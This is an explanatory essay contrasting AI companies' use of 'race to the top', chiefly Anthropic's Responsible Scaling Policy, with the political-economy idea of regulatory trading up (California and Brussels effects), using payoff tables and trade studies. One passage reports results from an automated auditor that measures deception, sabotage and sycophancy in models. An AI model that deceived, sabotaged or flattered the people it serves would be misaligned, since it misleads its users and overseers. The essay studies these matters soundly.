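# "Race to the top" in AI: what companies mean by it and what political economists mean by it

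## Races between firms and races between governments

"Race to the top" means competition that pushes standards up instead of down, but people use the phrase for two rather different things. It can describe a carmaker that builds all its cars to California's emission rules, including those it sells in states with weaker rules. It can also describe an AI company that publishes a policy on how it will handle dangerous capabilities in its models, some months after a rival published one.

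The carmaker meets California's standards because state law bars the sale of cars that fail them and the Californian market is too big to give up. It then builds all its cars to those standards because one production line costs less than two. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) describes this mechanism for exporters in general, and the political scientist David Vogel named it the California effect. The carmaker may dislike the rule and still follow it in places where nobody requires it.

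The AI company's case need not involve a government. The company may have wanted to look as responsible as its rival to customers and recruits, or its staff may have read the rival's policy and thought it a good idea. Either way, the company acted because of something another firm did. The two cases look much alike from outside, though, because in each a firm does more than local law requires.

### The terms

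A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. The boundary is loose, and a company can drop out of the group if its models stop improving while others advance.

A safety framework is a policy in which a frontier developer ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

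These frameworks have an if-then structure. If a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a certain level of ability in some dangerous domain, the developer says it will have a set of safeguards in place. For example, if a model reaches Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the company commits to keeping at least its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include classifier guards (automated filters that screen for dangerous uses), access limits, and security controls. The original policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time, but the company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026.

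Two companies can both publish a framework but set very different thresholds and safeguards. The number of published frameworks is therefore limited evidence of how similar companies' practices are.

A standard is mandatory if a government can punish a firm for breaching it, and voluntary if ignoring it breaks no law. The RSP began as a voluntary standard. According to Williams and Freund, frameworks like it then served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, and Anthropic now publishes a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties. Whether this kind of document is voluntary or mandatory can therefore depend on the place and the year.

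A jurisdiction is a territory whose government can make and enforce rules. Countries and US states are jurisdictions, and for most purposes here the European Union is too.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it, such as smoke that drifts over a state border. A catastrophic AI accident would be an extreme case, because most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. Externalities distort the choices of governments as well as firms. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano 2014), a survey of how US states compete over company law, gives the general rule that a state will do too much of something when it can push the costs onto non-residents, and too little when non-residents share the benefits. By this reasoning, states will adopt too few safety rules that protect people well beyond their borders.

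### Why standards fall

In a collective action problem, every member of a group would be better off if they all did something, but each does better by leaving it to the others. A race to the bottom is a collective action problem about standards. Competitors lower their standards because each fears losing business to a laxer rival, and they all end up with standards lower than any of them would have chosen.

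Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to keep a safeguard. A firm that keeps it makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 2 to each firm because a disaster anywhere would hurt the whole industry. Keeping it costs that firm 3 in delay and lost customers. The numbers are invented, and the table shows one firm's payoffs.

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the safeguard** | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
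| **Firm drops it** | 2 | 0 |

The firm gains 1 by dropping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both drop it and get 0, although each would have had 1 if both had kept it. Now suppose there are *n* firms, and each firm that keeps the safeguard bears a cost *c* and gives every firm, including itself, a benefit *b*. The same problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*. If *c* is higher than *nb*, the firms would rather drop the safeguard even as a group, so no agreement among them will preserve it. The public might still want it, because the payoffs exclude the harm to everyone outside the industry.

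Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for dropping its pause commitment. According to Williams and Freund, the company argues that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind while less responsible ones took the lead. Under the new policy, Anthropic will adopt safeguards beyond a modest fixed set only if other companies do so too, or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think the problem is real, but add that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should be pushing harder for regulation. Any company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise would also find this argument convenient, so a company's use of it is weak evidence that its rivals would have overtaken it.

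There are two obvious ways out of the trap, one for each of the two cases at the start. Suppose a firm that drops the safeguard while its rival keeps it now loses 2 in reputation. Against a careful rival, dropping the safeguard is then worth 0 and keeping it is worth 1, so the firm will keep it. If the rival drops it, the firm still does best to drop it too. A developer that visibly adopts the safeguard first can therefore lead the other to adopt it, but the arrangement fails if either expects the other to drop it. This is roughly the hope behind "race to the top" as AI companies use the phrase. The 2 is invented, and whether real reputational losses are anywhere near large enough is an empirical question.

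Now suppose a government imposes the loss of 2 on any firm that drops the safeguard, for instance by shutting it out of a market. A firm then does better by keeping the safeguard, whether its rival keeps it (1 against 0) or drops it (−1 against −2). No firm has to set an example, and a rival that drops the safeguard gives the others no reason to follow as long as the government enforces the rule. The carmaker is in this position.

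Governments, like firms, can race to the bottom. A state with a strict rule may lose employers, investment or tax revenue to a laxer neighbour, so it relaxes the rule, and then the neighbour relaxes its own. This happens only if firms can leave cheaply, care enough about the rule to leave, and escape the rule by leaving. The last condition fails when the rule covers what a firm sells. A carmaker that moves its factory out of California, for example, must still meet California's rules to sell cars there. Firms also do not always leave when they could. Bradford notes that businesses have not moved to pollution havens in large numbers, and that capital has not fled high corporate taxes in the way critics of globalisation feared, though she allows that some examples of a race to the bottom remain.

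### Where the phrases come from

*Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (Brandeis, 1933) is the classic account of such a race between governments. Brandeis disagreed with the US Supreme Court's decision to strike down a Florida tax on chain stores, and explained how American states had given up their limits on corporations. Limits on a company's capital had once been universal. New York capped a business corporation's capital at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890. New Jersey meanwhile loosened its law, allowing companies to incorporate there while doing all their business elsewhere.

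New York abolished its cap in 1890 after companies began to leave for New Jersey charters, but they kept leaving. In 1892 the governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on the New Jersey act, on the ground that the company would otherwise get its charter from New Jersey. The state loosened its law again later that year and revised it once more in 1901. These changes did not win the big companies back, and the seven largest trusts of 1904 all had New Jersey charters.

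In Brandeis's reading, the big industrial states still believed in the limits but had concluded that "it was futile to insist upon them", since any company could escape by incorporating elsewhere. Later writers often credit him with the phrase "race to the bottom", but he wrote that the race "was one not of diligence but of laxity". His account is persuasive because it rests on more than the order of events, which alone could not rule out that New York and New Jersey had both come round to the same view of corporations. Brandeis could also point to the governor's stated ground for the General Electric charter, and to a Massachusetts complaint that companies had used other states' laws "to the detriment of this Commonwealth".

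The phrase, in nearly its present form, comes from a 1974 *Yale Law Journal* article on Delaware by William Cary, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Delaware had by then replaced New Jersey as the favourite state for incorporation, and it had good reason to want to keep that position. According to Romano, incorporations brought in an average of 17% of its tax revenue between 1966 and 2000. Cary argued that managers choose where a company incorporates, so states that want the fees will write laws that please managers at shareholders' expense. He called this a "race for the bottom".

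Ralph Winter, then a law professor and later a judge, replied in 1977. He argued that a company whose home state lets managers abuse shareholders will have a lower share price and find capital more expensive, and that eventually it will fail or a buyer will replace its managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore pick states whose law suits shareholders, and states compete to supply such law. Other scholars called this a "race to the top", in contrast to Cary's phrase. *Trapped in a Metaphor* (Ahdieh, 2009) points out that Winter's reply did not contain those words. Winter used them only in later work and soon backed away from them.

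"Top" in that debate meant law that shareholders like, not law that protects the public. Romano explains that this could seem good enough because company law governs relations between managers and shareholders, who bear its costs and benefits themselves, so it has no significant externalities. That defence of competition between states does not apply to pollution or dangerous AI models, where much of the harm falls on outsiders.

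Ahdieh's main complaint about the debate is that it conflated states' competition for company charters with managers' competition for investors' money. If capital markets work as Winter thought, he argues, any credit for well-run companies should go to the competition between managers. On this view, scholars spent thirty years arguing over which way the states were racing, though that race explained little of the result. With AI, the main risk is the opposite error of crediting firms with what governments brought about.

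Scholars of trade later applied "race to the top" to governments, using "top" to mean strict. Bradford uses the phrase for domestic rules that become more stringent as economies become more integrated, the reverse of what critics of globalisation had predicted. Writers on AI apply it to firms. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic's new policy supports a "race to the top" through a commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if the company has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. In both fields, the phrase is the opposite of "race to the bottom".

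For any supposed race to the top, the question is which of two processes the evidence supports. In one, a firm's practice leads other firms to adopt it without legal compulsion. In the other, a government's rule spreads because firms want access to its market. If a developer publishes its first safety framework in 2026, the publication alone doesn't show which process led to it, because rivals published theirs earlier and California and the EU now have laws that cover such documents. An outside shock could also have pushed several companies to act at once, without any of them copying another.

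## What AI companies mean by a race to the top

Among AI companies, Anthropic is the main user of the phrase, and it used it when announcing the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. If frontier labs adopted such policies as a standard, Anthropic wrote, "we hope this might create" a race to the top that turned competition towards solving safety problems. The reasoning was that a company that has promised not to scale up its models without the right safeguards can keep up with its rivals only by getting those safeguards ready. In this version the race starts after rivals adopt the policy, whereas in most later versions the race is the process of getting them to adopt it.

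### How Anthropic has used the phrase

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the phrase at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 November 2023. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said he wanted to encourage a race to the top in "RSP-style frameworks", with companies and countries building on each other's ideas. This sounds more like collaboration than a race, since nobody in it stands to lose customers or staff.

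In 2024 Amodei put more weight on rivalry. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for *TIME*, reported that he hoped the RSP would pressure competitors into similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. Amodei also said he wanted to rid the industry of its "prisoner's dilemma", the game theorists' name for a collective action problem with two players, like the one facing the two developers in the example above as they decide whether to drop a safeguard.

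Amodei gave his fullest account to the podcast host Lex Fridman in November 2024, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. About twenty minutes in, Fridman asks what it takes to win against OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Amodei answers that Anthropic has a theory of change (an account of how its actions are meant to produce the result it wants) called Race to the Top, which means getting other companies to behave well by "setting an example". He counts it as a success if a rival follows that example, even if the rival wins customers by doing so.

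He comes back to the idea an hour later, when Fridman asks why he left OpenAI. He says it is unproductive to argue with a boss about how to run a company, and better to start another one and run it your way. If people like its practices and it stays competitive, others will copy it. He thinks it hardly matters who wins a race to the top as long as the good practices spread, just as it doesn't matter who wins a race to the bottom, because everyone loses.

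Anthropic also lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its company values. *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic's undated description of the company, uses more forceful wording than "setting an example". It says that developers "must compete" to build the safest and most secure systems, and that Anthropic wants to set the industry's bar and drive others to do the same. It adds that "the market agrees", a claim about what customers want.

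When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2026, it described four hopes it had had for the original policy. One was a race to the top, in which announcing the RSP would encourage other companies to introduce similar policies, which might become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. The others were that the policy would force Anthropic's own teams to treat safeguards as launch requirements, that models crossing the capability thresholds would provide evidence to persuade others of the risks, and that governments would help by the time the necessary safeguards were too hard for one company. The phrase has a narrower meaning here than in the Fridman interview, where it stood for the company's whole strategy.

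Uses of the phrase by other developers are hard to find. Six months before the RSP, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected nearly the opposite of a race to the top, that others working on tools like ChatGPT would not put safety limits on them (Mollman 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers*). The OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba came closer to the idea in August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic published joint safety research. In OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, he asks how the industry can set a standard for safety and collaboration "despite" the money invested and the war for talent and users. Zaremba treats competition as an obstacle to a common standard, whereas Amodei wants to use it to produce one.

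The chipmaker Nvidia used the phrase as a retort that summer. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, a spokesperson accused Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture against open-source AI and said that this was no "race to the top". Regulatory capture means bending rules to favour the firms they are supposed to restrain. Nvidia used the phrase as a general term of approval, without referring to firms copying each other's safeguards.

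### Why a rival would follow

Amodei's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside an AI model by studying its internal activity. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and a pioneer of the field, worked on it at the company from early on. Amodei told Fridman that the work had no commercial application for three or four years, but that Anthropic published its results anyway. Other companies then took it up. He said some were inspired by it and others worried that Anthropic looked more responsible than they did. He also asked recruits who had chosen Anthropic for its interpretability work to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down, and those companies soon had interpretability teams too. Anthropic lost that advantage and had to find a new one, but Amodei thinks this is good for the wider system.

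This account is plausible, but it depends on Amodei's reading of other companies' motives, and he has an interest in it. In the same interview he says that he and his collaborators worked heavily on interpretability at OpenAI before they left, so at least one rival did not get the idea from Anthropic. Researchers elsewhere may also have taken up interpretability because the science was getting more promising. A research team is also easy to copy, since a company has to pay for salaries and computing time but doesn't have to delay a product or make its model refuse a paying customer.

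The interpretability story mixes several reasons a rival might copy a practice, and each works only under certain conditions. One is that the rival sees the practice and decides it is a good idea. Amodei gives OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, as an example. Anthropic had already introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written list of principles, and he thinks others discovered its advantages, though he also says Anthropic could learn from the Model Spec.

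Setting an example is enough to change a rival's behavior only if the rival can see the practice in enough detail to copy it and had previously thought it more costly or less useful than it is. Anthropic, for instance, reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, which could persuade a company that had feared they would be ruinous. But an example won't persuade a company that already estimates the costs correctly and finds that they exceed its own share of the benefit, because the example doesn't change the company's incentives.

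Staff can change those incentives. A company that cannot hire good researchers because it neglects safety has a reason to stop neglecting it, provided that such researchers are scarce, that they care more about safety than about whatever else the company can offer, and that its managers know why they are losing them. Employees can also push for change from inside, and Amodei says people at other companies responded to the RSP by pushing harder for something similar where they worked. This requires employees with some influence, and recruitment weakens it, since every safety-minded researcher who leaves for Anthropic is one fewer to argue for safety at their old company. Amodei himself left OpenAI to set an example rather than stay and argue.

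Reputational pressure comes from a wider audience, including journalists, politicians and the public. "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor," Amodei says. A rival will adopt a practice if looking irresponsible would hurt it more than the practice would. But it will adopt the practice properly only if the audience can tell a real safeguard from a vague document with the same title, because otherwise it can earn the same credit with much less effort. Amodei says he wants rivals to copy the substance as well as the appearance, and he trusts researchers to know the difference. This suggests that pressure from staff will lead to better copying than pressure from headlines.

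At Bletchley, Amodei described another route, in which a company's policy serves as a prototype for law. Companies try out frameworks, and governments turn the best elements into testing and auditing regimes with real accountability. For this to work, lawmakers have to accept the prototype, make it enforceable, and pass it despite opposition from companies that would rather not comply. Amodei told Fridman that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were "pretty staunchly against" SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that resembled the RSP in some of its main ideas. The governor vetoed it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states, while the company said it was working on safeguards that governments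 had yet to require.

A company can evidently want credit for voluntary safeguards and still resist compulsory ones. If a law requiring safeguards passes, a rival adopts them because the government will otherwise punish it. The first company may deserve credit for the law, but the rival's compliance is not what companies mean by a race to the top.

### When customers do the work

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet is that "a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, rivals will follow even without moral motives or government pressure, because they will lose business if they don't.

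In this invented example, a safeguard costs a firm 3, and a firm with the safeguard takes 5 in profit from a rival without it. The table shows one firm's payoffs.

| | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival does without |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm adopts the safeguard** | −3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| **Firm does without** | −5 | 0 |

If neither firm has the safeguard, one can gain 2 by adopting it first. That leaves the rival at −5, so the rival adopts the safeguard too and gets back to −3. The first firm then also falls to −3, and both are worse off than if neither had adopted it. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but it now benefits the public, because both firms end up with the safeguard.

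If the safeguard attracts business worth only 2 in profit, the rival loses 2 by ignoring the safeguard and 3 by copying it, so it doesn't copy it. The first firm would get 2 − 3 = −1, so it has no reason to adopt the safeguard. In general, the mechanism works when the business at stake is worth more than the safeguard costs.

Even with a gain of 5, a firm that looked ahead might hesitate to go first, because it collects its 2 only until the rival catches up. Suppose the payoffs are per quarter, the firm is planning for ten quarters, and the rival copies after *k* of them. The firm's total is 2*k* − 3(10 − *k*) = 5*k* − 30, which is positive only if the rival takes more than six quarters. Faster copying is therefore better for the public but weakens the commercial reason to go first. A company that values the safeguards for their own sake, and is glad to see its rival adopt them, might go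 first anyway. Anthropic says it is such a company, and the strategy partly depends on that being true.

Customers do pay for some kinds of safety. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a Stanford interview (McDowell, 2026) that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, which don't want a model that makes things up or produces harmful outputs. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, goes further and argues that the pressure to release new models has itself given developers strong incentives to make them behave as intended. He cites results from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through long, realistic scenarios to draw out behaviour such as deception, sabotage and sycophancy, while a second model scores the result. In those results, misaligned behaviour fell markedly over 2025 in models from Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

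Those scores fit the two-firm example, because deceptive or sycophantic models annoy the people who pay for them. The scores would also have fallen if training and auditing methods had simply improved, and Rinehart doesn't separate the two explanations. He notes that xAI was "a different story altogether", though it was competing against the same companies.

The mechanism weakens when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. A law firm cares whether a model invents court cases, but as a buyer it has much less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen, since the firm is no more likely than anyone else to be the victim. It may dislike the association, or fear that a disaster would bring the whole industry down, but neither concern is a reason to pay more to one supplier than to another. Customers are therefore least likely to start a race to the top on safeguards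 against biological weapons and against models that escape human control. These safeguards are also the main subject of the RSP.

Customers can also press a company to release a model it has held back for safety. Daniela Amodei said that safety and business had been completely aligned "until pretty recently", but that the tension is now about time, because capabilities are growing faster than developers can understand the risks. Anthropic had held back a new class of model, Mythos, from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and customers were telling the company they wanted access. In the terms of the example, the gain of 5 has become a loss, and a rival that releases a similar model sooner gets the gain instead.

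The strategy also requires Anthropic to stay competitive, because few rivals will copy a failing company. Some of the critics Perrigo describes think this is itself harmful, since every strong model Anthropic releases adds to the pressure on other companies to hurry. Anthropic's history shows that restraint can achieve little when a company has no product on the market. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, but the race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

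### Aim, prediction or finding

A company can aim for a race to the top even if no rival joins in, and a prediction that rivals will follow can turn out wrong. Claiming that they did follow requires evidence that they changed and that the first company's practice was the reason.

In 2023 Anthropic described a race to the top as an aim, using verbs like "hope" and "encourage". A year later, Amodei predicted to Fridman that people will copy a successful company with appealing practices, and gave interpretability as an example of this happening. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that within a few months of the RSP "the other companies all followed suit". This was a stronger claim than he had made to Fridman, whom he told that some companies still had no such policy and that this was a reason for regulation. In 2026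 Anthropic again described the race as something it had hoped for, and assessed how far that hope had come true.

"Race to the top" is safest when used to name an aim. The prediction that rivals will copy a company's safety practices is reasonable for practices that customers or researchers can see and value, but doubtful for those that mostly protect third parties. For the reasons already given, the interpretability example can't confirm this prediction. A better test is what rivals did about safety frameworks and why.

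### The adoption problem

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025 that even if competition does push developers towards more safety, this would not be enough. He accepts that competition improves some things. Developers hurry to fix models that are unreliable enough to upset customers, and once one company has a fix, the others are under pressure to find their own. But pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He calls the difficulty of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices the adoption problem, and he points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

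Suppose five developers have safeguards that score 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 out of 10, and a race to the top raises the first three to 8 but leaves the other two unchanged. The average rises from 3.2 to 5.6. For hallucinations this is mostly a success, since each customer is harmed only by the model it bought. But someone who wants to use a model to make a weapon can still go to one of the developers at 2.

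Amodei agrees with most of this. He told Fridman that for some AI dangers, it doesn't help if three out of five companies are safe and the other two are not. He also said that nobody should trust companies to keep to their voluntary plans unsupervised, though he likes to think that Anthropic would. At Bletchley he had already described such policies as a prototype for regulation and "not intended as a substitute" for it. Adler grants that Anthropic has not, to his knowledge, claimed that a race to the top is sufficient, and blames some media coverage for giving that impression. He wants governments to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices, and Anthropic agrees, at least in principle.

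They could still disagree about where the floor should be. Amodei wants rules that are "surgical", because he expects badly targeted ones to waste people's time and permanently turn opinion against regulation. He said the purpose of a uniform standard is to make sure the industry does what most of it has already promised. Such a standard would cover the companies that promised nothing and any that broke their promises. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI think tank, wanted more. He told Perrigo that it was now up to governments to build the rules around these policies so that companies are "not the ones setting their own thresholds". A law that only made the majority's existing promises compulsory would enforce a floor the companies had chosen.

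## What political economists mean by a race to the top

Trade scholars use "race to the top" for a process in which one government's strict rule leads other governments to tighten their own. David Vogel set out the idea in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, in reply to critics of globalisation. His claim was fairly limited. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) states that economic integration can strengthen consumer and environmental standards "under certain circumstances", and a good deal of later research has examined those circumstances.

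### How a strict rule spreads

Trading up begins in a large, rich market, where voters are wealthy enough to care about clean air or safe food and their government sets a strict standard for some product. Foreign firms must then meet the standard or stop selling there. If the market is big enough, most redesign their products. Some then build everything to the strict standard, like the carmaker that sells in California, because one production line costs less than two.

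In the last step, other governments change their own rules. An exporter that already meets the strict standard has little to lose from the same rule in its home country, and may gain from it, because rivals that sell only at home would have to pay for a redesign too. Environmental groups already want the rule. Writers on regulation call this kind of alliance between businesses and campaigners "Baptists and bootleggers", after the American preachers and illegal liquor sellers who both benefited from bans on alcohol. With part of the industry now in favour, the home government adopts a standard at or near the foreign one.

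In *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, Swire (1996) finds two further mechanisms in Vogel's book. Firms inside the strict market may want strict rules because complying is often easier for them than for foreign competitors. A strict rule in one place also shows that firms can meet it at reasonable cost, which weakens a common argument against adopting it elsewhere.

Vogel's leading example is cars. The 1970 US Clean Air Act allowed California to set stricter emission standards than the national ones. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level and let California go further. Four years later, twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia announced that they would follow the newer Californian rules. Stricter standards therefore spread from California twice in 25 years, but the order of events doesn't show how much of this came from carmakers' costs,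 since the eastern states also had smog of their own.

### A firm with two markets

In a hypothetical example, a firm sells 100 units a year in a strict market and 100 in a lax one, and earns 10 on each. Meeting the strict standard costs 3 a unit, and running a separate production line for each market costs a further 400.

| What the firm does | Strict market | Lax market | Second line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
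| Leaves the strict market | 0 | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Runs two lines | 100 × 7 = 700 | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | −400 | 1,300 |
| Complies everywhere | 100 × 7 = 700 | 100 × 7 = 700 | 0 | 1,400 |

The firm complies everywhere because a second line would cost 400, while bringing the 100 lax units up to standard costs only 300. Customers in the lax market therefore get the strict product, although nobody there requires it. If a second line cost 200, the firm would earn 1,500 with two lines and would sell the strict product only in the strict market. An online service that can switch a feature off country by country is close to this second case, since its second line costs almost nothing.

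In general, suppose the firm sells *S* units in the strict market and *L* in the lax one. It earns *m* a unit before compliance costs, compliance costs *c* a unit, and a second product line costs *F*. Complying everywhere is more profitable than running two lines when *F* > *cL*, and more profitable than leaving the strict market when *S*(*m* − *c*) > *cL*. A bigger strict market makes the firm more likely to stay. With the numbers above, it will stay if it can sell at least 43 units there.

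If the firm sold 200 units in the lax market instead of 100, it would earn 2,100 by complying everywhere and 2,300 by running two product lines. Firms that sell mostly under lax rules are therefore less likely to apply a strict standard abroad, unless they can't separate their products at all.

In the table, the firm has no reason to want a new law, since it earns 1,400 whether or not the lax market adopts the rule. But suppose the lax market is its home, and a local rival there sells a cheaper version that doesn't comply. If the firm complies everywhere, the rival takes 30 of its 100 home customers and the firm's profit falls to 170 × 7 = 1,190. It then does better to run two lines and earn 1,300. But if the home government adopts the strict rule, the rival has to comply too, and the firm keeps its customers and earns 1,400. The firm would therefore pay up to 100 to get the law passed.

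Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, describe carmakers in developing countries that export but can't always build the same clean car for every market. A car that meets stricter emission limits costs more to build, and customers at home may not pay the extra. It also often needs better fuel than is sold in countries with lax rules.

The same firm would lobby against the law if its second line cost only 200, because it would earn 1,500 without the law and 1,400 with it. When separate lines are cheap, firms therefore don't spread the standard themselves, and exporters lose their reason to lobby governments to adopt it.

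### De facto and de jure

Bradford calls it the de facto Brussels effect when firms apply an EU rule to their business worldwide, and the de jure Brussels effect when other governments then write the rule into their own law, often because exporters have asked them to.

Phone chargers are an example of the de facto kind. In 2022 the EU adopted a law requiring phones to charge through a USB-C port. Apple had resisted a common charger, but it gave the next iPhone a USB-C port in every country, including the United States, which has no such law. Japan's privacy rules are closer to the de jure kind. While negotiating a trade deal with the EU in 2017, Japan set up an independent agency for privacy complaints, in line with the EU's new rules.

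Earlier work on trading up concentrated on governments that formally adopt the stricter rule. Bradford thinks governments often don't do this, and writes that "often there is no race to the top". Much of the world's business follows EU rules on competition, privacy and food safety while the United States and others keep their own laws. Firms follow the EU's rules because they would otherwise lose the market, though many would have preferred different rules. Bradford regards this as one jurisdiction overriding others, which differs from governments competing to be strict.

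A firm that can't separate its markets may have to meet the strictest parts of several countries' rules at once, which would make its overall standard stricter than any one government requires.

A standard that has spread only de facto is less secure than a law. In the example, the strict product disappears from the lax market if a second line becomes cheaper than 300 or if the strict government relaxes its rule. A law in the lax market would keep it there. Governments that do adopt the standard as law can usually put it into effect easily, because the larger companies have already adjusted to it.

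### The conditions

Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make trading up more likely, and Bradford lists five for the Brussels effect. The lists overlap a good deal.

The strict market has to matter to the firms. An EU directive on scrapped vehicles covers recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals in cars. According to Bradford, it had little effect on American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in the EU, but Korean and Japanese carmakers sold many there and adjusted. Export markets influence countries in a similar way. Vogel and Kagan cite work by Hoberg, Banting and Simeon on Canada, which tightened its car emission standards as California and the US government tightened theirs. Hoberg thought Canada was lucky to have the US as its neighbour. If Canada had sent 80% of its exports to Mexico instead of 3%, he wrote, the balance of pressures would have been quite different.

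The value of the market also has to exceed the cost of adjusting. Sebastian Princen, whose research Vogel and Kagan summarise, compared two European measures that affected the United States and Canada. One was a ban aimed at fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps, and both countries strengthened their policies to some degree, Canada more than the United States. The other was a ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones. American producers lost an important export market, but the US government did not change its rules. Princen argues that the United States could adopt new rules on traps at little cost, while giving up hormones would have been expensive. He gives the same explanation for why the United States also declined to follow European rules on genetically modified food.

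The strict government must be able to enforce its rule, which requires the power to keep goods that violate it off the market and people who understand the product. Bradford thought in 2014 that many fast-growing Asian economies would take time to acquire this capacity. International trade rules must also allow the government to turn the goods away, because an exporter that can sell the old version anyway has no reason to change it.

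The government must want strict rules. Rich countries often do, at least for consumer and environmental protection. Bradford says that the United States set the world's norms in these fields until the 1980s, and that the EU has done so since. The political scientist Miles Kahler points out that rich countries may prefer looser rules in areas such as finance and telecommunications, and their market power could then spread those rules.

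Trading up works much better for rules about products than for rules about how firms make them. The German scholar Fritz Scharpf gives the example of steel. Steel from a furnace with high sulphur dioxide emissions is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls, so installing the controls gives a steelmaker no advantage in foreign markets. Swire adds that a strict government usually can't use its market to make outside producers adopt cleaner processes. California can refuse to let dealers sell a dirty car. But to regulate a Nevada factory that pollutes Nevada's air while making a clean car, it would have to monitor a plant in another state, and the US Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down laws that discriminate against goods from other states.

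Swire concludes that Vogel's account does not cover most environmental law, including rules on factory pollution, water quality and the protection of forests and wetlands. The same division exists within the EU. Jonathan Golub found that the EU often harmonised product standards near the level of its greener members, but its production standards were often lowest-common-denominator bargains, which codified what most members already did.

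A rule about production can also spread if the strict government can make access to its market depend on compliance. The ban on trapped fur was a rule about production, and it worked to some extent because the European Community attached it to the sale of the fur. Perkins and Neumayer also report that Germany, the leading buyer of Indian leather, set environmental standards for it, and India then banned the import and production of the chemicals that German law specified.

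Firms must also be unable to escape the rule by leaving. Bradford thinks the EU has been influential partly because it mostly regulates consumer markets, where the customers are unlikely to move. A high tax on financial transactions, by contrast, might send the trading elsewhere. Swire points out that even consumers can sometimes leave. Delaware is small, and many New Yorkers live near a state border, so people in either state could drive out to buy a product that their own state had banned. Firms can also avoid a state's rule on equipment that doesn't need to be there. If California had required double hulls on oil tankers, shippers could have delivered the oil through other states.

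Finally, somebody in the lax country has to want the rule. Exporters may, for the reasons in the example, but Princen also stresses environmental and consumer groups. He expects a lax country to follow more readily when its own groups have some political strength and want the same things as groups in the strict country.

### What the evidence shows

Researchers have found it easier to reject a race to the bottom than to confirm a race to the top. Besides the finding that few firms move to pollution havens, Vogel and Kagan cite David Wheeler of the World Bank, who found that air quality improved in major cities in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States as trade grew. Fear of losing business may still have kept governments from going as far as their citizens wanted. Trade also may not have caused the improvement, since countries tend to regulate pollution more effectively as they get richer.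 A test of trading up has to connect a country's rules to the markets where its firms sell.

Perkins and Neumayer graded the emission standards for new petrol cars in up to 147 developing countries in 2008, from 0 (nothing as strict as the EU's Euro 1 standard) to 4 (equivalent to Euro 4). They measured country *i*'s exposure to strict rules abroad as the sum of *w_ik* × *y_k* over all its trading partners *k*, where *w_ik* is the value of the cars and car parts that *i* exports to *k*, and *y_k* is the strictness of *k*'s own standard. A country that exports 2 billion dollars' worth to a market at level 4 and 1 billion to a market at level 0 would score 8.

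Countries with higher scores from 2003 to 2007 had stricter standards of their own in 2008. After adjustment for income, the number of cars on the road and foreign investment in the car industry, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 90.2% higher odds of a standard one step stricter. For a country with even odds of reaching some level, that would raise the chance from 50% to about 66%.

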